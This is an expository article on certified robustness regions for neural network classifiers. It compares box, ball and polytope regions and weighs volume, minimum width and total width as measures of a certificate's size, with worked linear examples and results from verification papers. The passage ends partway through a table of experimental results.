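# The shape of certified input regions: boxes, polytopes, and volume against minimum width

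## What a certified input region is and why it is usually a box

A neural network classifier sorts inputs such as photographs, files or sensor readings into classes. Its answer can flip when someone alters the input too slightly for a person to notice. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. Attack programs search for adversarial examples, but they are heuristic and can miss some (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*), so a failed attack proves little. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that the classifier gives the same label to every input in some set around the original. Somebody has to choose the shape of that set before the proof can start, and the usual choice is a box, which allows each input feature its own interval of values.

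### The margin and the certified region

Write x for the input, a list of d numbers called features. In a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels each feature is the brightness of one pixel, and d is 784. The classifier computes one score per class, and its label is the class with the top score. Call the label of the original input c. At any other input x', the margin is the score of c minus the highest score among its rivals:

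m(x') = score of c at x' − highest score of any other class at x'

The label stays c as long as the margin is positive. A certified region is a set of inputs that contains x and for which the margin has been proved positive at every point. Proving this is a minimisation problem, because it is enough to show that the smallest margin in the region is above zero. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen call that smallest margin the region's robustness level in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*.

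### Three balls, and a cube with its edges set free

The simplest region is a ball, meaning all inputs within some distance ε of x. Three distances are common. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all features, the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest absolute change in any single feature.

In two dimensions, with x at the origin and ε = 1, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The ℓ2 ball is the disc whose edge passes through those four points. The ℓ∞ ball is the square with corners at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and its sides touch the disc at the same four points. These shapes look similar on paper, but the balls differ greatly when there are many features, so a radius means little unless one knows which distance it uses. For example, changing all 784 pixels of a small image by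 ε keeps the image inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, but moves it 28ε in the ℓ2 distance and 784ε in the ℓ1 distance.

The ℓ∞ ball is a cube with edges of length 2ε. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) replaces the shared ε with a separate half-width e_i for each feature. In two dimensions, this turns the square into a rectangle, and the same change turns the ℓ2 disc into an ellipse. In general, the cube becomes a box centred at x, in which feature i can range from x_i − e_i to x_i + e_i. The d half-widths describe the box.

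A general box has a lower end l_i and an upper end u_i for each feature, with x_i anywhere between them, so it takes 2d numbers to describe. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen search over boxes of this kind. Letting x sit off-centre is useful when the certified property fails close to x on one side only, or when x is at the end of the permitted range. For example, a black pixel cannot get darker, so half of any interval centred on it covers values that no image has. Some papers, such as *FullCert* (2024), describe a general box by its centre and radius, but that centre is the midpoint of the box and may be far from any input of interest.

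### Why boxes suit the arithmetic

The main technical reason for boxes shows up already on a single neuron. Take a classifier with two features and two classes, and let its margin be

m(x) = 3x_1 − x_2 − 0.4

At the input (0.5, 0.5) the margin is 0.6. To keep the numbers round, let a tie count in favour of the current label.

Suppose each feature may now move within its own interval. The features do not constrain one another, so the worst case for each one can be read off from the sign of its weight. The first feature has a positive weight, and the margin is smallest when x_1 is at its lower end. The second has a negative weight, and the worst value of x_2 is its upper end. For any weights w, the minimum of w·x over a box is the sum of w_i l_i over the positive weights plus the sum of w_i u_i over the negative ones. That takes one pass through the features. For a centred box the rule becomes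 shorter still: subtract |w_i| e_i for every feature from the margin at x. In the example, the box keeps the label exactly when

3e_1 + e_2 ≤ 0.6

Half-widths of 0.1 and 0.3 reach this limit. The formula also shows that a centred box can leave out safe inputs. Raising x_1 or lowering x_2 only increases the margin, so if both features lie between 0 and 1, the general box with x_1 from 0.4 to 1 and x_2 from 0 to 0.8 is as safe as the centred box with x_1 from 0.4 to 0.6 and x_2 from 0.2 to 0.8, and has four times the area.

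Adding a sloping constraint to the centred box, such as x_2 ≤ x_1 + 0.2, gives a polytope, which is a bounded set defined by linear inequalities. The worst corner of the box, (0.4, 0.8), violates this constraint. Because the constraint links x_1 and x_2, their worst values have to be found together, which gives the point (0.4, 0.6) and a smallest margin of 0.2. This can be done by hand for two features, but with hundreds of features and many constraints it is a linear program that needs a solver, and a proof about a network involves such a problem at many neurons.

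This argument favours boxes over general polytopes, but it is a much weaker reason to prefer cubes to the other balls. The minimum of w·x over an ℓ2 ball also has a one-line formula (the value at the centre minus ε times the Euclidean length of w), and so does the minimum over an ℓ1 ball (the value at the centre minus ε times the largest |w_i|). Boxes have the further advantage that an interval for every feature gives an interval for every neuron in the next layer, and those intervals form another box.

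### Verifiers and bound propagation

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that every input in a proposed region gets the same label. A complete verifier always answers yes or no, given enough time. An incomplete one may also return "unknown", and Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen observe that incomplete verifiers tend to be faster. An "unknown" result is not evidence that an adversarial example exists. Search algorithms that grow or shrink a region usually treat the verifier as a black box, and their efficiency is then measured by the number of oracle calls, or queries to the verifier.

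Most incomplete verifiers use bound propagation. In the simplest form, the verifier computes an interval for each neuron in the first layer with the sign rule, passes both ends of the interval through the activation function, and repeats this for each later layer until it has intervals for the scores. If the lower end for class c is above the upper end for every other class, the verifier has proved that the network assigns class c to every input in the region.

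A small example shows the weakness of plain intervals. Let one input vary between 0 and 1, let two hidden neurons both copy it, and let the margin be the first neuron minus the second plus 0.5. The true margin is 0.5 everywhere. Interval arithmetic uses each neuron's range of 0 to 1 but ignores that the two neurons are always equal, so it gives the margin a range from −0.5 to 1.5. Because that range includes negative values, the proof fails even though the region is safe.

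Linear bound propagation repairs much of this by writing each neuron as a linear function of the input plus an error term. The activation function makes this difficult. The most common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its graph has a kink. Liu and colleagues enclose the graph between two parallel lines. For a ReLU whose input z lies between −1 and 1, the lines are z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. When z cannot change sign inside the region, the ReLU is exactly linear and adds no error. Longer edges let more neurons change sign, so the bounds loosen as the region grows. For a network of N layers with at most n neurons each, Liu and colleagues report that plain intervals take on the order of Nn² operations and linear bounds take on the order of N²n³. They found that neither method always gives the tighter bound, and their program keeps the tighter one at each layer.

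A loose bound makes the certified region smaller than the region where the property actually holds. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) extended linear bounds to activations such as tanh and sigmoid. Because these bounds can be loose, the distance it certifies is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Complete verifiers can build on the same bounds through branch and bound, which splits the problem when a bound is too loose. Each split treats negative and positive inputs to a given ReLU as separate cases, so the ReLU is linear in each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors, won the 2026 edition of the field's annual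 contest. The number of cases can grow exponentially with splitting. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with four neurons per layer, so no known algorithm settles every such case in polynomial time. They also show that, for networks applied repeatedly to their own output, the problem remains hard when the input region is a box, even though boxes make each step of the arithmetic quick to compute.

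Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a bound on a network's exact output might not hold for the deployed network, because the computer running it rounds numbers at every step. This caveat applies to certified regions of every shape.

### Format, readability and the range of a pixel

Boxes are also customary. Verifiers take queries in a shared language, VNN-LIB, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes as the de facto standard. In *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the example query for the older version of the language gives a lower and an upper bound for each input variable, then a condition on the outputs that describes failure. In a robustness query, failure means that some input in the box has another label, and the verifier certifies the region by proving that no such input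 exists.

Sources disagree on whether the older version could also state sloping constraints. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among its missing features, while Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. The new grammar does allow them, and the 2026 contest included a benchmark from control theory whose regions are rings between two level curves of a function. The format therefore no longer requires boxes, but the tools still work best on them. *AutoSpec* (2024), a method that generates specifications from data, uses only boxes because they express many practical properties and current verifiers handle them efficiently. It leaves other polytopes to future work.

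A box also makes a certificate easy to use, because it gives one tolerance per feature, which an engineer can check against the known error of each sensor without doing any geometry. In images, every pixel has a smallest and a largest possible value, so the set of all possible images is itself a box. Restricting a certified box to possible images therefore leaves a box, whereas a disc cut off at the edge of the permitted range is no longer a disc.

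### What a box cannot express

A box lets each feature vary independently within its interval, so it cannot represent the constraint that two features change together. Suppose a lamp makes a whole image brighter or darker by up to 0.1. All 784 pixels change by the same amount, so the resulting images lie on a line segment. The smallest box around that segment also contains images the lamp could not produce, such as one in which alternate pixels brighten and darken in a checkerboard pattern. A verifier that works on the box has to prove the label for those images too, and may fail because of one of them.

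Rotations and shifts cause the same trouble. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) note in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* that geometric transformations do not give regions with linear constraints on the pixels. They work instead with the parameters of the transformation, where a range of angles is again an interval, and use another program to enclose the resulting images. Changes of weather or artistic style have no obvious parameter. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) describe such changes in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* as directions in a generative model's latent space, where each point is a short list of numbers from which the model generates an image. Both groups deal with dependence between pixels by changing the coordinates.

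### Most verification optimises no shape

Most verification work does not optimise the shape of the certified region. The user picks a radius, and the verifier checks a single cube of that size. Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Safety Guarantees in Neural Networks Safe?* that most existing approaches maximise the region's volume, but this describes only some of the work that lets the edges vary, including that of Liu and colleagues.

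Under the contest's rules, a typical instance consists of an image, a given ε, a network and a time limit. One benchmark uses a radius of 1/255 throughout, and one on traffic signs tries the radii 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. A benchmark built on a large image network departs from the cube because it lets anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values vary, but its proposer picked those pixels at random beforehand. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) also defines its problem with a fixed ℓ∞ ball. Research on training robust networks measures results at a fixed ε too. Kaulen and colleagues define certified accuracy as the share of test inputs for which the network is provably robust within that ε.

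Some work looks for the largest certified cube around x, which is still a search for a single number, the radius. Cubes around x are nested, so if one is certified, all smaller ones are too, and binary search finds the largest. With 256 candidate radii, this takes eight calls to a complete verifier. *Interval Certifications for Multilayered Perceptrons via Lattice Traversal* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026) gives logarithmic algorithms for this case.

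When the half-widths of a box can vary independently, certified boxes are not always nested. Inclusion is the natural way to order regions, because a certified region that contains another proves everything the smaller one proves and more. But it cannot rank every pair of boxes. In the two-feature example, suppose box A has half-widths 0.1 and 0.3, and box B has half-widths 0.05 and 0.45. Both use exactly the budget of 0.6, but A allows more change in the first feature and B allows more in the second, so neither contains the other.

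Papamichail and colleagues describe the boxes around x as a lattice, meaning that any two have a largest box inside both and a smallest box around both. The largest box inside A and B is their intersection, which is certified because it is part of a certified region. The smallest box around them has half-widths 0.1 and 0.45 and would need a budget of 0.75, so it contains inputs with another label. Two certified boxes therefore cannot in general be merged into one larger certified box.

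Many maximal boxes remain, and extending any of them along any feature would admit an input with another label. None of them contains another, so choosing one requires a measure of size. Different measures select different boxes even in the small example. Among A, B and the cube with half-width 0.15, which also uses the whole budget, A has the largest area, B has the largest sum of edge lengths, and the cube has the longest shortest edge.

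## Volume, shortest edge and total width as measures of size

A measure of size reduces a box's edge lengths to one number. Volume is the product of the edge lengths, minimum width is the smallest edge length, and total width is their sum. Dividing the total width by the number of features gives the average edge length.

### Three best boxes for one classifier

Let δ1 and δ2 be the changes to the inputs of a classifier with two features. Suppose the label holds while 4δ1 + δ2 ≤ 4, with ties again counting in favour of the current label. By the sign rule, a centred box with half-widths e1 and e2 is then safe as long as 4e1 + e2 ≤ 4. One unit of half-width in feature 1 uses up the whole limit of 4, while one unit in feature 2 uses a quarter of it.

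A cube with half-width e uses 5e of the budget of 4, so the largest cube has e = 0.8, edges of length 1.6 and an area of 2.56. No centred box has a longer shortest edge, because both its half-widths would have to be above 0.8, which would exceed the budget.

Substituting e2 = 4 − 4e1 into the area 2e1 × 2e2 gives 16e1(1 − e1), which is largest at e1 = 0.5. The box with the largest area therefore has half-widths 0.5 and 2, and its area is 4.

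Maximizing total width puts the whole budget into feature 2, because each unit of budget adds four times as much width there as in feature 1. The resulting box has half-widths 0 and 4, so it is a line segment with no area, and its certificate allows no change in feature 1.

| Centred box | Half-widths | Area | Minimum width | Total width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best cube | 0.8 and 0.8 | 2.56 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
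| Largest area | 0.5 and 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Largest total width | 0 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The same classifier, with the same robustness, appears in every row. Switching measures changes only which part of the safe set the certificate covers.

Total width is a better measure when features have limited ranges. If feature 2 could move by at most 2 in either direction, the remaining margin would go to feature 1, and maximizing total width would give the same box as maximizing area. With many features, maximizing total width widens the least sensitive feature to its limit, then the next least sensitive, until the margin runs out. The resulting box is in effect a list of features that barely affect the classifier's output. That can help explain a decision, but it describes robustness poorly because the features that matter most may get no tolerance.

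### The frontier between volume and minimum width

Many useful boxes lie between the cube and the box of largest area. If e1 = t and feature 2 gets the rest of the budget, the area is 16t(1 − t). For t from 0.5 to 0.8, feature 1 has the shorter edge, so the minimum width is 2t. Area and minimum width both fall as t moves outside this range in either direction, so boxes there are a poor choice by either measure.

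As t increases, each gain in minimum width takes away more area. Increasing t from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the minimum width by 20% and lowers the area by only 4%, from 4 to 3.84. Increasing t from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the minimum width by 14% but lowers the area by 24%, from 3.36 to 2.56. The area curve is flat at its peak, so choosing the exact maximum sacrifices minimum width for almost no extra area. A sensible compromise is to maximise volume subject to a lower bound on the minimum width.

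### The general linear case

The same calculation works for any linear classifier. Let m be the margin at the input and w_i the weight of feature i, with no weight equal to zero. A centred box is safe when the sum of |w_i|e_i is at most m, so |w_i|e_i is the part of the margin that feature i uses. The product of these parts is the product of the half-widths times a constant, and numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are all equal. At the volume optimum each of the d features therefore uses m/d:

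e_i = m / (d|w_i|)

In the example, this gives 4/(2 × 4) = 0.5 and 4/(2 × 1) = 2. Only m depends on the input, so the box changes size but keeps its proportions. Liu and colleagues point out that linear decision boundaries have this property.

The best cube has half-width m divided by the sum of the |w_i|, which is m/(d × mean), where "mean" is the arithmetic mean of the |w_i|. Compared with that cube, the volume-optimal box has

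- volume larger by a factor of (arithmetic mean / geometric mean)^d
- minimum width multiplied by arithmetic mean / largest |w_i|

The number of features is an exponent in the volume factor but does not appear in the minimum-width factor. In the two-feature example, the arithmetic mean of the weights is 2.5 and the geometric mean is 2, so the area grows by a factor of 1.25² = 1.5625 and the minimum width falls to 2.5/4 = 62.5%. With 784 features, half with weight 4 and half with weight 1, the means are unchanged and the minimum width again falls to 62.5%, but the volume grows by a factor of 1.25^784, or about 10^76.

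The frontier between volume and minimum width steepens in the same way as the number of features grows. Raising the minimum width by 20% from its value at the volume optimum reduces the volume by 4% with two such features and divides it by about nine million with 784. The geometric mean of the edges falls by only 2% in both cases.

The minimum, geometric mean and arithmetic mean are all power means, with exponents of minus infinity, 0 and 1. Other power means give boxes in between. Maximizing the harmonic mean (exponent −1) makes each half-width proportional to 1/√|w_i|. In the example, the resulting box has half-widths of 2/3 and 4/3, a minimum width of 1.33 and an area of 3.56.

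### The case for volume

The argument for volume starts from containment. In *ANCER*, Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) call one certificate superior to another when its region strictly contains the other's. Volume is consistent with this ordering, since a box with no zero-length edges has a larger volume than any box it strictly contains. Its minimum width is never smaller than the contained box's, but the two can be equal, because lengthening any edge other than the shortest doesn't change the minimum width.

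A further premise is that safe regions are lopsided. Eiras and colleagues argue that a ball can reach only as far as the closest decision boundary, while real classifiers' boundaries lie at different distances in different directions. Within a fairly small ball, often only a few directions lead to adversarial examples. A single radius then describes the worst direction and gives little information about the rest of the neighbourhood, whereas volume increases when any edge gets longer.

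Total width also respects inclusion and increases with every edge. Volume differs because it is the product of the edge lengths. Doubling any edge doubles the volume, and shrinking any edge to zero makes the volume zero, so a volume-optimal box, unlike the line segment, has nonzero width in every feature.

Volume is also convenient to optimise. Liu and colleagues minimise −Σ log e_i instead of maximising the product, because this function is convex and numerically more stable. For a linear classifier, the safe half-widths also form a convex set, so any local optimum is global. This is a weak reason to prefer volume to the other measures, because the sum and the minimum of the edges are concave, and maximising either over the same set has the same property. With a neural network, the safe half-widths need not form a convex set, so a search can stop at a local optimum whichever measure it uses.

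A superset has a larger volume, but a region can have a larger volume than another without containing it. The box with half-widths 0.5 and 2 has 56% more area than the best cube but does not contain it. Liu and colleagues plotted boxes for a two-feature network and found that a box with a larger area was not always wider in both features, because one edge could grow at the expense of the other. Eiras and colleagues maximise volume, but to show that an ellipsoid is a strictly better certificate than a ball, they compare the ellipsoid's shortest half-axis with the ball's radius.

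One could also defend volume by assuming that the changes to the input are random. If they are uniformly distributed over some range, the box's share of that range is the probability that the certificate covers a change. In the example, with both changes between −4 and 4, the best cube covers 4% of the range and the box of largest area covers 6.25%. This defence fails in high dimensions, where the probabilities are too small to matter. For a 784-pixel image with brightness from 0 to 1, a box whose edges are all 0.2 covers about 10^−548 of the possible images. Multiplying that probability by 10^76 would still leave it at about 10^−472.

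### The case for minimum width

Minimum width suits cases where an attacker can change every feature by up to r and will choose the most damaging combination. The certificate covers every such attack exactly when the shortest half-width is at least r, so extra width in other features does not help. With r = 0.7, the best cube in the example covers all these attacks, but the box of largest area does not. The classifier still withstands them, because the worst change uses 4 × 0.7 + 0.7 = 3.5 of the budget.

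This argument assumes that the attacker can change every feature by the same amount. If the attacker can instead change feature 1 by 0.4 and feature 2 by 1.8, the worst attack uses 3.4, and the box of largest area covers it while the cube does not. A defender who knows these limits can have a verifier check the exact box they define, without maximising anything. Measures of size matter when the limits are unknown, or when one certificate has to serve several purposes.

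*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of measure for randomized smoothing, a technique that classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. One measure is a certified radius, which depends on the direction with the least noise, and the other is based on volume. When Hong, Kundu and colleagues train a network to choose the noise, they use a separate loss for each measure. The two losses favor different noise shapes, for the same reason that the cube and the 0.5-by-2 box differ.

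*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues against treating the size of a certificate as the effort an attack would take. A certificate can exist for a wrong prediction or for an input that someone has already attacked, and attackers can use certificates to guide their search. The objection applies to volume as much as to minimum width, because both measure how much of the input space a proof covers.

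### Insensitive features and unreadable numbers

The most serious objection to volume follows from the formula e_i = m/(d|w_i|), which gives every feature an equal share of the margin, including features that hardly affect the decision. If 782 features of weight 0.001 are added to the two in the example, the volume-optimal box uses 99.7% of the margin on the added features. Their half-widths reach 5.1, while the half-width of feature 1 drops from 0.5 to 0.0013. The best cube has a half-width of 0.69, so it allows more than 500 times as much change in feature 1, the most sensitive feature.

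Range limits can reduce this effect considerably. If no half-width may exceed 1, the 782 insensitive features all reach that limit and together use only 0.782 of the margin. Feature 2 also reaches it, and the remaining margin gives feature 1 a half-width of 0.55, about 80% of the cube's. The limits help only if the insensitive features reach them.

Volume ratios are also very hard to interpret, because modest and substantial gains in width both produce enormous ratios. Liu and colleagues give edge lengths for one image from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28 handwritten digits. For an ordinarily trained network, the best cube had a half-width of 0.0402, and the half-widths of their unequal box had a geometric mean of 0.0450. The mean was 12% larger, but the volume was about 10^38 times as large. For a network trained to resist attacks, the cube's half-width was 0.0568 and the box's geometric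 mean was 0.1462, which is 2.6 times as large and makes the volume about 10^322 times as large.

Losses compound in the same way. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, a 2023 paper that collects safe boxes, includes a lemma on fitting a box to a grid.

If every edge is longer than k grid steps, trimming the box to the grid keeps at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of its volume, where d is the number of features. With k = 100, each edge loses at most 2% of its length. A box with two features then keeps at least 96% of its area, but with 784 features the guarantee drops to about a ten-millionth of the volume.

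Regions with nearly equal volumes can also give different certification bounds. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) studies attacks that change only a limited number of pixels. The smallest convex region containing all such attacks is the intersection of a box and a polytope. As the number of features grows, the volume of this intersection becomes almost equal to that of the polytope alone, but the bounds computed over the intersection are still significantly tighter than those computed over the polytope.

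Papers usually avoid the huge numbers by taking the d-th root of the volume. Liu and colleagues report the geometric mean of the half-widths, Eiras and colleagues define a "proxy radius" for ellipsoids on the same principle, and Hong and colleagues note that their volume measure is equivalent to it. Taking the root turns the factor of 10^76 back into 1.25, but it doesn't change how the boxes rank, so insensitive features have as much influence on the ranking as before.

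The geometric mean of the half-widths can also be mistaken for a certified radius. The box with half-widths 0.5 and 2 has a geometric mean of 1, but raising both features by 1 uses 5 of a budget of 4 and changes the label. Hong and colleagues accordingly call their measure auxiliary, not a formal guarantee. The geometric mean is never smaller than the certified radius, and the two are equal only when all directions have the same scale. Comparing one method's geometric mean with another method's radius therefore favours the first method.

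Volume can also be hard to compute exactly for the whole safe set. For a linear classifier with two classes and bounded pixels, the complete safe set is a cube cut by one flat boundary. Gunluk (2026), in *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes*, notes that computing the volume of such a shape exactly is already #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Gunluk's algorithm approximates the volume to within a chosen relative error in polynomial time if the number of cuts is fixed, so one can estimate what fraction of a linear classifier's safe set a box covers. The safe set of a neural network has no comparably simple description.

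### Units and rescaling

Features often have different units. If feature 1 is a temperature and feature 2 a pressure, total width adds degrees to pascals, and minimum width compares them. Both results therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Recording feature 1 in units a tenth the size changes the half-widths from 0.5 and 2 to 5 and 2, which moves the shortest edge from feature 1 to feature 2.

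Volume is more robust to the change of units, which multiplies the volume of every box by ten and so leaves the ranking and the optimal physical box unchanged. A box's volume is still meaningless on its own, but this stability is probably the best argument for using volume when the inputs are measurements of different kinds.

To repair minimum width, divide each edge by a scale suited to its feature, such as the known error of a sensor, the range of the feature or the change an attacker could plausibly make. Call the scales a_i. Maximising the smallest e_i/a_i means growing a box of fixed proportions until it touches the boundary, and for a linear classifier the half-widths are

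e_i = a_i × m / (sum of |w_j|a_j)

With scales 0.5 and 2 in the example, this formula returns the box of largest area. Every box on the frontier is optimal for some choice of scales, so rescaling replaces the choice of shape with a choice of scales, which someone who knows the application can justify.

All pixels of an image share a unit, so the problem is milder for images, but the choice of scale still matters. Liu and colleagues scale pixels from −1 to 1. A half-width of 0.0568 on their scale is 0.0284 on the scale from 0 to 1, and a box in 784 dimensions has 2^784 times as much volume on their scale.

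### Slack beyond the weakest edge

Minimum width has the opposite fault to volume because it ignores every feature except the one with the narrowest range. Suppose that in the example the label also changes whenever δ1 exceeds 0.4. The largest cube now has half-width 0.4 and uses only 2 of the budget of 4. The half-width for feature 2 could increase to 2.4 without narrowing the range for feature 1, which would raise the area from 0.64 to 3.84. Both boxes have a minimum width of 0.8, even though one contains the other.

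Maximising the minimum width first and then extending the other edges fixes this. Here, that gives a box with half-widths of 0.4 and 2.4, which also has the largest area, so the measures no longer conflict. In the original example, the same procedure cannot enlarge the best cube, because the cube already uses the whole budget.

The conflict between the measures therefore depends on whether the same boundary limits all the features. If a separate boundary limits the weakest feature, the other edges can grow without shortening that feature's edge. If one boundary limits all the features, lengthening one edge requires shortening another. Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results on attack-resistant networks. They suggest that the decision boundary runs almost parallel to some feature axes, so their algorithm can lengthen those edges without shortening the others much.

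With three or more features, the order of extension also matters. Extending the box along one feature until it stops may use up slack that several features could have shared. Repeating the rule avoids this by lengthening all the remaining edges together, fixing any that can grow no further, and continuing with the rest.

### Nearest face and shortest edge

In a box centred on the input, the distance from the input to the nearest face is half the shortest edge. If the input can be off centre, maximising one does not necessarily maximise the other.

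The greatest distance a certified box can have between the input and its nearest face equals the radius of the largest certified cube centred on the input. This is because a box whose faces are all at least r from the input contains the centred cube of radius r, whose own faces are r away. The greatest length a certified box's shortest edge can have, if the box contains the input, equals the side of the largest certified cube with the input inside it or on its surface. This is because a box whose edges are all at least s long contains a cube of side s that also contains the input.

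The difference appears when the original rule, 4δ1 + δ2 at most 4, is combined with a limited range for each feature. Suppose feature 1 can fall by at most 4 and feature 2 by at most 1 before reaching the bottom of their ranges, and both have plenty of room to rise. Falling is harmless here, so every good box extends to the bottom of both ranges, and only the upward limits remain to be chosen.

| Maximised quantity | Change in feature 1 | Change in feature 2 | Distance to nearest face | Shortest edge | Area |
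|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest face | −4 to 0.8 | −1 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 8.64 |
| Shortest edge | −4 to 0.2 | −1 to 3.2 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 17.64 |
| Area | −4 to 0 | −1 to 4 | 0 | 4 | 20 |

The box of largest area has the input on its boundary, so its certificate covers no increase in feature 1, even though its shortest edge is 4. Maximizing total width gives the same box. The box with the longest shortest edge is only slightly better, with a tolerance of 0.2 where 0.8 was possible.

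Against an attacker who can push features up or down, the relevant measure is the distance from the input to the nearest face, and "minimum width" is a misleading name for it. *Interval Certifications for Multilayered Perceptrons via Lattice Traversal*, by Papamichail and colleagues, requires only that a box contain the input, and treats centred cubes as a separate case. Their later paper, which introduces the apothem as an alternative to volume, reports its gain over earlier work as minimum edge length. When a box may be off centre, its minimum edge length does not determine how close the input is to a face.

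### Pixels at the end of their range

If an image has a black pixel, the lower face of any box of possible images around it passes through that pixel's value. Counting that face would make the distance to the nearest face zero, however robust the classifier is. Counting only faces with possible inputs on the other side avoids this. The measure is then the radius of the largest cube around the image whose part inside the permitted range is certified.

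Removing that part halves the box's edge along a black pixel, which changes the optimum for the shortest edge. If feature 1 in the example is a black pixel, δ1 cannot be negative. The best cube still has radius 0.8, but its edges are now 0.8 and 1.6. Half-widths of 8/9 and 4/9 make both edges 0.89, which lengthens the shortest edge but nearly halves the tolerance in feature 2. If the box may also be off centre in feature 2, the shortest edge can reach 1, but the box then allows no increase in feature 2.

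Volume comparisons between centred boxes are less sensitive to the limits on pixel values. Liu and colleagues set no such limits in their optimisation problem, so for each black pixel, half of the box's edge covers impossible values. In an image with 400 black pixels, removing those halves divides the volume by 2^400, or about 10^120. Every centred box that stays below the upper end of the range shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of these boxes by volume does not change.

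The sign of the weight also matters. In the example, brightening the black pixel lowers the margin, so the pixel uses part of the budget. If brightening it raised the margin instead, no possible change to the pixel would lower the margin, because a black pixel can't be darkened. The whole budget would then go to feature 2, and the radius of the largest certified cube, cut off at the range limits, would rise from 0.8 to 4.

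## Searching for boxes of large volume or total width

A formula gives the best box for a linear classifier, but finding one for a neural network requires a search program. The program can return a box that is too small because the verifier is too loose to certify a larger safe box, the search stops early, or the objective rewards a different kind of size from the one the user wants. Liu and colleagues built an early search program in 2019. Li, Ji and colleagues extended it to off-centre boxes in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, and Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared both methods with their own system, MaRVeL. The experiments provide much evidence about the verifier and the search, but none isolates the effect of the objective.

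### Maximising volume by gradient

A binary search finds the largest cube because a cube has only one radius. A box has d half-widths, so Liu and colleagues use a gradient, which shows the effect of a small change in each half-width and so gives a direction for changing them all at once.

Their program minimises −Σ log e_i while keeping the margin above a small positive constant everywhere in the box. Bound propagation gives a lower bound on the score of the current label and an upper bound on each rival's score. The box passes if the lower bound exceeds every upper bound by that constant. Bounding the scores separately adds some looseness, because it pairs the lowest value of one score with the highest value of the other even when the two rise and fall together.

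The search also needs the derivatives of the final bounds with respect to each half-width e_i. For a ReLU whose input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the two enclosing lines have slope u/(u − l), and the upper line lies −ul/(u − l) above the lower one. Both expressions are explicit functions of l and u, which depend on the half-widths, so the chain rule gives the derivatives. For other activation functions, Liu and colleagues likewise require a slope with an explicit formula.

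The remaining difficulty is to enlarge the box without breaking the constraint. Let v be the certified margin minus the required constant, so that a box passes when v is at least zero. With two classes, the augmented Lagrangian method minimises

−Σ log e_i + λ(v − y) + (ρ/2)(v − y)²

Here ρ is a positive weight, λ is a multiplier that starts at zero, and y = max(0, v + λ/ρ) absorbs surplus margin. Each round lowers this expression by gradient descent on the half-widths, then adds ρ(v − y) to λ. With more than two classes, each rival class has its own v, λ and y.

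The classifier from the previous section, which allows 4e_1 + e_2 up to 4, shows how the rounds converge. If the bounds are exact and the small constant is omitted, v = 4 − 4e_1 − e_2. With ρ = 1, the first round gives half-widths e_1 = 0.556 and e_2 = 2.225, so 4e_1 + e_2 exceeds 4 by 0.449. The multiplier drops to −0.449, and the second round gives 0.506 and 2.022, which reduces the excess to 0.045. Getting this close without the multiplier would require ρ = 11, and getting closer would require even larger values, which make the problem numerically unstable.

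The box still breaks the constraint slightly, so a final loop multiplies every half-width by 0.99 until the box satisfies it. Here, two steps are enough, giving half-widths of 0.496 and 1.982 and an area of 3.93, where the maximum possible is 4. With 784 features, each step reduces the geometric mean of the half-widths by only 1% but divides the volume by about 2,600. A poor search can make the certified box smaller but not invalid, because the loop returns only a box that satisfies the constraint.

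### How much unequal edges gained

Liu and colleagues tested the method on fully connected networks with three hidden layers, using the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (grey-scale pictures of clothing) and SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers). They trained each network once in the ordinary way and once on images altered by the projected gradient descent attack. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

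The table gives average half-widths over the test images. For the unequal boxes, these are averages of each box's geometric mean.

| Dataset and neurons per layer | Ordinary: cube | Ordinary: box | Ratio | Attack-trained: cube | Attack-trained: box | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | 0.0295 | 0.0349 | 1.18 | 0.0692 | 0.1678 | 2.43 |
| MNIST, 300 | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
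| MNIST, 500 | 0.0319 | 0.0360 | 1.13 | 0.0436 | 0.1167 | 2.68 |
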